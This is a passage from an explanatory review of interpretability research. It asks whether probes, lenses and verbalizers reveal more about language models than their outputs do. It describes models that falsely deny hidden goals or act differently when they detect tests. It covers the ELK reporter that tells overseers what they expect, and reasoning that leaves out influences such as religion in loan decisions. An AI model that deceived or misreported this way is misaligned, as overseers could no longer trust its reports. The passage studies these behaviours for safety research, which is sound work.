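| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The text-only control matched or beat both verbalizers on four of the six tasks. LIT did better on the two about athletes, but that isn't clear evidence that the activations gave it extra information, because LIT is trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before it answers. With a second model, Ministral 8B, the text-only control scored higher both on athletes' sports (0.83 to 0.78) and on average (0.68 to 0.61).

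This is unsurprising given the limit above. For a model that can match countries to currencies, "United States" already determines "dollar", so the activations can add almost nothing.

A verbalizer might work by recovering the input text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method did at least as well as LIT at the same layer on four of the six tasks.

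Li and colleagues then built a test where the text isn't enough. PersonaQA consists of biographies of invented people, with facts such as their country and favourite food. The target model learns these facts in training, but the verbalizer does not. In the first version, the facts matched stereotypes about the names, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. In a version with made-up names and attributes, both verbalizers scored zero on all six questions, although the target model had learned the answers.

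The verbalizers did just as badly on the reverse test, in which Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer and gave it activations from a model that had never seen those facts. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. LIT got between 12% and 45% of the answers right, depending on the question, so it must have been using its own knowledge.

These failures count against the two verbalizers more than against activations in general. Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the target's activations, and 18% to 38% of the time it correctly identified attributes of people who weren't in its training data. These rates are hard to interpret because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would get some of them right.

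### Information that only one model has

A model's activations can contain a lot that any competent reader of the text would also know. To separate this from information specific to the model, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations. Each probe used activations from a question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. Because that depends on the model, its own activations should have an advantage.

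The study tested how well probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, a probe on another model's activations did as well as one on the model's own activations for all three models in mathematics and for two of them on factual questions. One reason is that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their results matched on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that a question is hard for Gemma is also a sign that it's hard for Llama.

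Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% across all three models and all three datasets. There was still no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if one model remembers a fact and another doesn't for reasons that can't be guessed from the question, while a hard maths problem is hard for every model.

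The comparison puts the other models' probes at some disadvantage. If Gemma's activations indicate whether Gemma will succeed, they give the wrong prediction for Llama on every question where the two models' results differ. But this disadvantage exists only if activations contain information specific to one model's success, which is what the study set out to show.

### What the output probabilities already contain

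Information missing from a model's answers can still be available without its activations. When Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B about 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, it answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The activations therefore appear to carry information that the answers do not.

Most of that knowledge was in the model's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next token before choosing one. The score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" was generally higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. But "YES" always scored higher than "NO", even when the conclusion was invalid. When Villuri and colleagues subtracted from this difference a single constant fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%.

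Prompting matched the probe. Four worked examples brought the model to 81.4%, mainly by removing the same tilt towards "YES". When the model could reason at length before answering, it reached 90.2%, compared with the probe's 89.8%. A study that compared the probe only with the bare question would have been a clear example of the elicitation confounder.

The probe's advantage over the logits shrank in larger models:

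| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| "YES" score minus "NO" score (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

(The 8B model's written answers are worse than the 4B model's largely because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO".)

The gap was wider on a task that the smallest model could only partly do. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given point. After two or three moves, the logits reached an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. After four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581, so there was little for either method to detect.

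In another test, models wrote their own conclusions, and the text alone was enough to predict whether they were correct. For the 4B model, ten surface features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Wrong answers were often fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text.

Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, so the results may not apply to models that conceal things. A model that has learned to deny a goal might also learn to keep that goal out of its logits. The model organisms from Hollinsworth and colleagues had not done so, since the probabilities of their replies revealed false denials about as well as a probe did.

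### Models whose words cannot be trusted

The argument for reading activations matters most for a model that might deceive people. If a safe model and a dangerous one would give the same answers on every available test, no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. Training makes this worse because, as Villuri and colleagues point out, it rewards answers that people accept but does not directly supervise internal states. A model under heavy pressure to sound friendly may learn to say the right things without learning to disguise how it arrives at them. Some safety researchers have concluded that only interpretability, the study of models' internals, could provide reliable assurance that a model is safe.

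One reply is that this argument holds activations to a lower standard than text. The tools for reading activations also make large errors. Sparse autoencoders, for example, reconstruct activations only approximately. Most importantly, it is very hard to show that a concept is absent, as with the probe that never flagged the Fanatic's own rationalisations.

Text-based methods can also do much more than ask politely. Investigators can:

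- edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it is not in a test
- put the same question to many copies that can't coordinate and look for contradictions
- train the model further to be more forthcoming
- set up a situation in which it seems safe to misbehave

A sufficiently capable model might get past all of these, but it might also get past a probe. On this view, neither approach will be highly reliable against systems far more capable than people, and it is sensible to use both because they fail in different ways.

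Activations can reveal deception that a judge reading only the text would miss, which is a better argument for using them than the claim that they are uniquely trustworthy. Suppose a judge catches 80% of deceptive replies and a probe catches only 50%. If their misses are independent, using both cuts the share that gets through from 20% to 10%, though it also produces more false alarms. If the probe catches only what the judge already catches, it adds nothing. The probe's value therefore depends on how much it adds to the judge, which is the conditional gain that Hewitt and colleagues measure. This gain can be large even if the probe does worse than the judge in every direct comparison.

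Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend prompting more strongly, as a behavioural science in which a researcher varies the input in a controlled way and observes how the output changes. They argue that playing card games with an intelligent alien species would teach us things that would be hard to learn by dissecting it. Researchers discovered through prompting that models can learn a task from a few examples and that they do better at maths when told to think step by step. They think interpretability has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses that researchers already had, but they still regard it as complementary to prompting.

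Their definition of prompting includes the probabilities of a model's outputs as well as the text. By that definition, prompting could have revealed most of the hidden knowledge in Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

But part of their argument applies poorly to hidden states. They write that language models, unlike people, do not suffer from observer effects. A researcher can indeed reset a model and run the same experiment again. Within a conversation, though, the question itself can change the model's state, as Martorell and Bianchi found, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

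Holtzman and Tan also suggest that difficulty describing a task to a model in a prompt is a strong sign that the model lacks an accurate representation of the concepts involved. But this difficulty can have other causes. Qwen3-0.6B gave the same answer to every logic question while its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions. The models in Ferrara's experiments never named the injected pain, although it changed their choices.

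## States a model represents but cannot report

The best evidence that a model cannot report a state comes from cases where it clearly has the information, has no apparent reason to hide it, and still gets it wrong when asked. Silence is weaker evidence because the model may be withholding the information, as some models do when they leave something that influenced their answer out of their written reasoning.

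Arithmetic is one example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It probably learned that explanation from people's writing, whereas its way of adding developed because it produced the right digits.

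People have similar gaps. Visual illusions can distort what a person reports seeing without misleading the person's hand movements, a finding that Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) mention alongside the addition result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The brain has accurate information about the object but doesn't use it for the verbal report. A language model might likewise have some representations in a form it can use for its reports and others in a form it cannot.

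### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the division between states a model can report and states it represents but cannot report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They needed to find representations that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. The logit lens does this only roughly, because it reads every layer as if it used the same directions as the last one, and this assumption is less accurate in earlier layers. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first translates the activation into the last layer's directions.

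The translation comes from measuring what small changes do. If a researcher nudges an activation at layer ℓ and token position t, the final activations at that position and all later ones will change slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over passages, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

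lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activation being read, norm rescales it, and W_U is the model's matrix for turning a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

Averaging across contexts separates the words an activation generally makes a model more likely to say from those it promotes in just one context. Suppose a nudge in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three passages. The same nudge raises "eight" by 3 in the first passage only and "Halloween" by 3 in the second only. On average, "spider" rises by 2 and the other two words by 1, so the direction is interpreted mainly as "spider".

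*J-Space* (2026) gives a small demonstration on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" didn't appear until after layer 26.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the space of activations. The J-space is the set of activations you can build by adding together a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so without a limit on how many you can combine, you could typically build any activation. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a separate compartment of the model.

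In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, together accounting for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. *J-Space* points out that variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information, so this figure doesn't mean that the model can't report more than 90% of what it knows. The sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space are mostly about syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

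### Which part of a concept reaches the report

The J-lens finds directions that make a model more likely to say a word, so we would expect changing them to affect what the model says. The more informative test is whether the rest of a concept's representation can also affect what the model says.

Gurnee and colleagues first made concept vectors without using the J-lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the part that 16 J-lens vectors could best reproduce (the J-space part) and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

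They tested the two parts of the concept vectors in the experiment where the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. This time they swapped the chosen item for another using only one part of the vectors at a time, and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

A second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must first work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers again made vectors for the middle step without the J-lens and split them into a J-space part and a remainder. This time, the J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance.

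| What was swapped | New item in top five answers | Answer changes to fit the new middle step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row controls for an indirect route. Changing the remainder in one layer might cause later layers to work out the concept again and write it into the J-space, from which the model then reports it. To block this route, the researchers clamped the concept's J-lens coordinates, holding them at their values from an undisturbed run. The small effect of the remainder then disappeared or nearly disappeared, so this effect seems to have passed through the J-space.

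This is less conclusive for naming an item than for the questions with a middle step. The researchers say the clamp in the naming test covers every layer, and in the last few layers a J-lens vector is close to the direction that sets the word's output score. Clamping it there could stop the model from saying "rugby" regardless of how it represented rugby. The questions with a middle step have less of this problem, because the clamped concept is the spider or the ant and the output is a number.

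The percentages also don't measure how much each part contributes when nobody alters the model's activations. In the naming test, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so rescaling enlarged the J-space part much more than the remainder. The result shows that a change in the J-space part affects reports far more than an equally large change in the remainder.

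### Using a property without naming it

A model can use information that isn't in a reportable form, and the question it has been asked can determine whether the information takes that form. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after each of two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, which requires some sensitivity to grammar, and the other asked it to name a grammatical property of the passage.

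In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the word, the model produced "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top ten words of the J-lens anywhere in the passage. When asked what part of speech would come next, it produced "adjective", and words for adjectives appeared at three positions. The same happened with tense. The model continued a passage correctly in the past tense without "past" appearing, but the word appeared when the model was asked when the events took place.

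The model's predictions were consistent with the property in every case, so the researchers conclude that the model represented the property under both questions. Line-breaking showed the same pattern across eleven passages, with number words appearing only when a question required the count.

The model could report tense when asked, but while it was only predicting the next word, it did not represent tense in the form it uses for reports. The question seems to have put the label into that form. This makes it hard to learn from self-report what a model was representing a moment earlier, since an accurate answer doesn't show that the label was there before the question.

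A model's report can also fail to match its behaviour when the label is present. The researchers gave the model eight passages, one of them in Spanish, and swapped the J-lens vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected an inserted French sentence.

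"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks, including the two that the swap didn't affect. Seeing a word in the J-lens therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for the current task. In the Spanish example, the text the model wrote was better evidence of which language was guiding its writing than the answer it gave.

### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in a text that a model will read, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. The J-lens also lists tokens without showing how they relate, so a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom. Other methods, such as natural language autoencoders, describe activations in whole sentences,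 but Gurnee and colleagues note that these require more compute and may produce false descriptions.

This makes it risky to infer from a concept's absence in the J-lens readout that the model can't report it. For example, swaps involving small numbers often failed. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of "four" may not match the J-lens vector for the word. They also don't know whether the first third of the network contains nothing reportable or whether the lens can't read it. At some positions in the later layers, they can't make sense of the lens's top words.

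Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness argue in their part of the commentary that, if there is a true set of representations that a model can access for reports and reasoning, the J-space only approximates it. That set probably contains one representation for "dog", whereas the vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "dog". It may also contain more specific concepts, such as a dog that is doing something rather than having something done to it. They accept that the paper shows that certain representations are privileged, but are less sure that these form a single system, because many accessible representations could affect later words without having much else in common.

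Chinese may offer a way around part of the vocabulary problem, because some Chinese tokens express a whole phrase. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues studied Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes such tokens. They found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" tended to appear when the model read ambiguous text, such as a crossword clue or a line that might be from a poem. Weakening the directions for these tokens made the model more likely to miss a pun. For example, when told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it praised the nutritional value of eggs.

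Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies do something similar, but that single-token vectors can't show it. The result is preliminary, and weakening a direction can damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept. If the result holds up, whether a state seems to have a name depends partly on which language the tokens come from.

The same team had mixed results when replicating the main findings. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported, and tests involving translation and typing errors worked. Tests involving rhyme and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. On questions with a middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the vector for France may work partly because it resembles the one for Paris. In Claude, swapping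 the middle step took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which is evidence against that explanation for Claude.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token in all 11 layers tested on the small version of GPT-2, a much older model, and in 22 of 23 on the medium version. This is largely consistent with the results in Claude, where the J-lens is also the worst of three lenses at that task. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because they want the J-lens to show unspoken steps rather than the coming output. The J-lens also did worse on tokens further ahead, which is harder to explain this way. But the replication didn't test unspoken steps, and both versions of GPT-2 are tiny by current standards.

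### Facts that never reach the answer

Failures of recall are a different kind of inability. The model encodes a fact that ordinary words can express, but still fails to state it.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measures this with questions that have short factual answers. For each question, the paper collects correct and incorrect answers, pairs each correct answer with each incorrect one, and defines the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. It calculates this share once with external scores, such as the probability that the model would give an answer or would call it true, and once with scores from a probe on the model's activations.

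Across three open models, the probe revealed more knowledge than the external scores did, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, which explains some of the failures to produce one. It can't explain the 40% gap, because both kinds of score rank the same candidate answers. A general tilt towards "yes" accounted for most of Qwen's failure on the logic questions in Villuri and colleagues' study, but it can't explain the gap either, because adding the same amount to every answer's score wouldn't change the ranking.

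The probe was trained on answers labelled as right or wrong, an advantage the model lacks when it is asked whether an answer is true. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how little the model was trained to use what it knows, rather than a permanent barrier between its knowledge and its answers.

### Concepts without a human name

Some systems have concepts that people have never named. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. It outputs only moves, so it can't describe its concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for directions that separate the line of play it prefers from worse alternatives. They kept directions that were unlike anything in human games and that another version of the program could learn from examples.

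They then tested whether people could learn these concepts too. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and then tried new positions. All four improved. With so few players, practice might explain some of the improvement, but the study shows how a person can learn a machine's concept from examples, without a definition.

The J-lens can only return words, so it would have as much trouble with a concept like this as a prompted judge would. Researchers could still build a reading vector, because the program's own preferences provide the examples.

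People could also invent a name for a concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models need new words for concepts they don't already share. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a language model and trained only the numbers that represent it, using examples of a concept. They could then use the word in a prompt to get responses that fit the concept, and ask the model what the word meant.

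To check such an explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. Some did. Others contained what they call machine-only synonyms, which are words that seem unrelated to people but have the same effect on a model. A model can therefore give an explanation that works on models but is of little use to the person who asked. Most of the concepts in these experiments, such as flattery and short answers, already had names, so it's still unclear how well a model would explain a concept that people lack.

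### Noticing a planted concept

The best evidence that models can report inner states comes from experiments in which researchers plant a state, because the researchers then know the right answer. The success rate in Lindsey's concept injection study was about 20%. Later studies suggest that this rate depends heavily on how researchers plant the concept and how they ask the model about it.

Gurnee and colleagues planted J-lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5 while it read a question about injected thoughts, and the model named the planted concept in most trials. A J-lens vector is, by construction, a push towards saying a word, which could by itself explain this result. But the model didn't repeat a planted word such as "lightning" throughout its reply. The effect was concentrated where the model had to say what the thought was about.

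The researchers also found a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, that seem to specialise in copying J-space contents. Switching off the 1% of heads that scored highest for this copying cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't lower the rate.

A wrong answer in this kind of test may also have a traceable cause. When the researchers injected no thought but started the model's reply with a claim to have detected one, the most likely next word was "elephant". That word was already among the top J-lens words while the model was reading the question. The claim to have detected an injected thought was false, but the word "elephant" seems to have come from something in the activations.

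Naming a concept when the reply already has a slot for it is easier than detecting that a concept is present. *Latent Introspection* tests detection separately. The researchers injected a concept into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a first exchange with fixed wording. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. From the replies alone, a reader would conclude that the model had detected nothing.

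They then added a document that explained how a model could have access to its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. An injection also had almost no effect on factual questions with clear answers, so it didn't just make the model agreeable. But it shifted the answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than the answer about injection, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty.

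Uncertainty can't explain how the model could tell concepts apart. With a list of nine concepts and the most favourable prompt, the logit lens at layer 62 recovered "programming" with 99.9% probability, "death" with 89% and "truth" with 86%. It never recovered "cats" or "bread", although both are easy to name.

The information was also clearer inside the model than in its answers. Injected and ordinary runs differed most around layers 58 to 62 of 64, where the logit lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers then reduced it sharply. It is hard to say whether this counts as inability. The model loses something close to the right answer in the last layers, perhaps because it was trained to deny such things, which would make this more like withholding.

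None of this shows that a model's descriptions of its experience are accurate. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space in a band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 described its stream of consciousness in a flatter, more mechanical way. Its descriptions of imagined people, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news, became flatter in the same way. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so the change in the model's self-descriptions doesn't show that the richer ones were reports of something in the J-space.

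### Reporting what training has changed

Fine-tuning can also create a state whose content researchers already know. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. Models trained to choose risky options called themselves bold or risk-seeking, and those trained to write insecure code said that their code was insecure.

Every model gets the same question, so the answer must come from what training changed. This meets Singh and colleagues' requirement that a self-report depend on something a reader can't infer from the input. It doesn't prove that the model examined itself, because training on risky choices could make words like "bold" more likely in general. That might not matter for detecting a trait, as long as models with the trait reliably answer differently.

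The reports were less complete when the behaviour depended on a trigger. Some models could detect that their behaviour depended on an unusual feature of the prompt, but they couldn't output the trigger when asked for it directly. They could after further training that included examples with the behaviour before the trigger. They seem to have failed at first because they had learned the association only from trigger to behaviour.

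### Is the inability fixed?

In most of these cases, whether a model can report a state depends on the question it is asked and how it has been trained. Models could report the tense of a passage or the length of a line when asked a different question. With extra training, they could name a trigger and, in Ferrara's experiments, the injected pain.

It is hard to predict which prompts will work best. *Latent Introspection* tested 24 combinations of wording and background documents on the same model, and the model's accuracy ranged from 50.1%, about chance, to 84.0%. In the best combination, a long stretch of meaningless placeholder text came before a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. Falsely telling the model that someone had changed its weights worked about as well as correctly telling it that someone had changed its activations.

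The same prompt can also have opposite effects on different models. The explanatory document raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from about 50% to 70%, but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. A researcher who tried only the document on Llama, or only the plain question on Qwen, would have missed an ability that the other prompt reveals. Failure on one question, or on several similar ones, is therefore poor evidence that a model can't report something.

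However good the questions are, a model may still be unable to report everything it represents, because it can't put it all into reportable form at once. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the J-lens at any point, and older ones dropped out as new ones arrived. Asking about each thing a model represents, one at a time, may get good answers, but they still wouldn't give a complete report of its state at any one moment, especially since each question changes that state.

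Training a model to report its internal states can also change those states. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and trained it to write reflections on the principles that applied. In later tests, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" now appeared in the J-space, even though nobody had asked the model to reflect. The model also became more honest about bugs that an agent had fabricated, and its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. Because the training changed how the model acted, its new reflections can't be taken as reports of what it represented before.

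Training a model to report a state also requires examples of correct reports. Researchers could write them for Claude's method of addition, because they have traced how it works. For most states, nobody knows the correct description, and a model rewarded for plausible descriptions could learn to give the textbook explanation.

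## States a model could report but leaves out

When graders can't check a model's answers, training may reward the model for telling them what they already believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault.

### The vault and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some actions would let a thief tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and the footage would look just as good. If the predictor predicts the footage correctly in these cases, its computation must represent the tampering somewhere.

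Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can answer reliably only for situations they understand, so the reporter learns from simple cases, including obvious tampering. The researchers hope it will then answer honestly about tampering that people can't detect.

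This training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and describes them as "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

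| Situation | Diamond | A person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops the thief | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Training: the thief covers the camera with a crude photo | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| In use: the thief feeds the camera a perfect fake image | Stolen | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Training only compares the reporter's answers with people's labels. The two reporters give the same answer in every training case, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Collecting ten times as many cases of the same kind would not change this. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, however, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training favours the simulator.

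Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. They reject any strategy that fails in some plausible case, so they show only that this one is unsafe to rely on, not that it usually fails.

They also consider getting better labels from a trusted operator, who could run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates these observers would get some labels wrong. A reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all 100, would get them right but still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

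AI assistants could teach people the physics, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

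Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, which came from a later contest. Two situations can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. This rules out the plain simulator, but a reporter might also earn the reward by responding to some other difference between the situations.

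The simulator's wrong answer doesn't fit well under either inability or unwillingness. The predictor has the information, which is easy to put into words, and the reporter has no motive to hide it. Training has produced a reporter that instead says what a person would think. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as this kind of failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. In the vault example, the model's correct prediction of the fake footage is good evidence that it knows, but the evidence is rarely that clear for real omissions.

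### Influences missing from written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Studies since 2023, including Turpin et al. and Lanham et al., have found that this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer.

A common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. In one, a Stanford professor favours that answer, and in another, an automated grader expects it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead plants lines in the model's reasoning. One line tells the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because he is human and the model hates humans. In a milder version, the reason is that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. As the title indicates,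 these lines affect what models write, but the models don't acknowledge it. Lack of access is a poor explanation, because the model can read the planted line.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that nobody had planted. Their method requires only black-box access:

1. A language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests concepts that might affect the decision.
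2. For each concept, a language model rewrites many applications in two versions, one that promotes the concept and one that removes or weakens it.
3. The model under test gives its reasoning and a decision for each version.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the concept as a ground for the decision.

If a concept has no effect, decisions should flip in each direction about equally often. The method labels the concept an "unverbalized bias" when significantly more decisions flip one way than the other and the reasoning cites the concept in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

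For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. Over 2,500 applications, that is about 93 more approvals. In one pair with identical finances, the model rejected one version, citing too much debt, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debt. Neither response cited religion, and across all decisions that changed between versions, the model cited it 12.4% of the time.

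The study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, gender influenced five models' decisions without being mentioned, and race or ethnicity also influenced five. Across the three tasks, the unmentioned effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender effects all favoured women, and the race or ethnicity effects all favoured minority applicants. The method also found less familiar influences. For instance, both Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally.

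To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias and either hide it or state it in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly left out all 40 stated ones. It can still miss any influence that the first model doesn't suggest. A rewritten application may also differ in more than the intended concept, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate concepts for this reason.

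### Inability, unwillingness or no question

Arcuschin and colleagues leave open whether the omissions are deliberate. The loan example fits all three explanations.

The model may be unable to report religion's influence. It receives only one version of an application at a time, and the effect shows up only when someone compares many pairs. The model surely represents the applicant's religion, but it may not represent that religion affected its decision. There is no good evidence that it knows better, in Christiano and colleagues' terms.

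The model may also be unwilling to cite religion, because chat models learn in training that a lender shouldn't consider it. The model did cite religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions, which shows that it can give this reason, but not that the reason came from access to what had influenced the decision.

The prompt may also explain the omissions, since it asked for a decision but not for everything that affected it. Models differ in how much they mention without being asked. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to help much. QwQ-32B, which has this training, had as many unmentioned biases on the loan task as a related model without it.

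A model can mention a concept without disclosing that it influenced a decision. Grok sometimes notes an applicant's background and dismisses it as irrelevant to the loan, which the study counts as a mention. If the background did affect the decision, Grok's reasoning contains a false statement, but the method will still leave the concept out of its list.

Finding these influences didn't require access to activations. Editing the applications revealed the influence of religion, which a judge who read a single rejection would have had little reason to suspect. A probe for religion wouldn't have shown whether it affected the decision, since the probe should respond to any application that mentions the applicant's faith.

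### When training removes the mention

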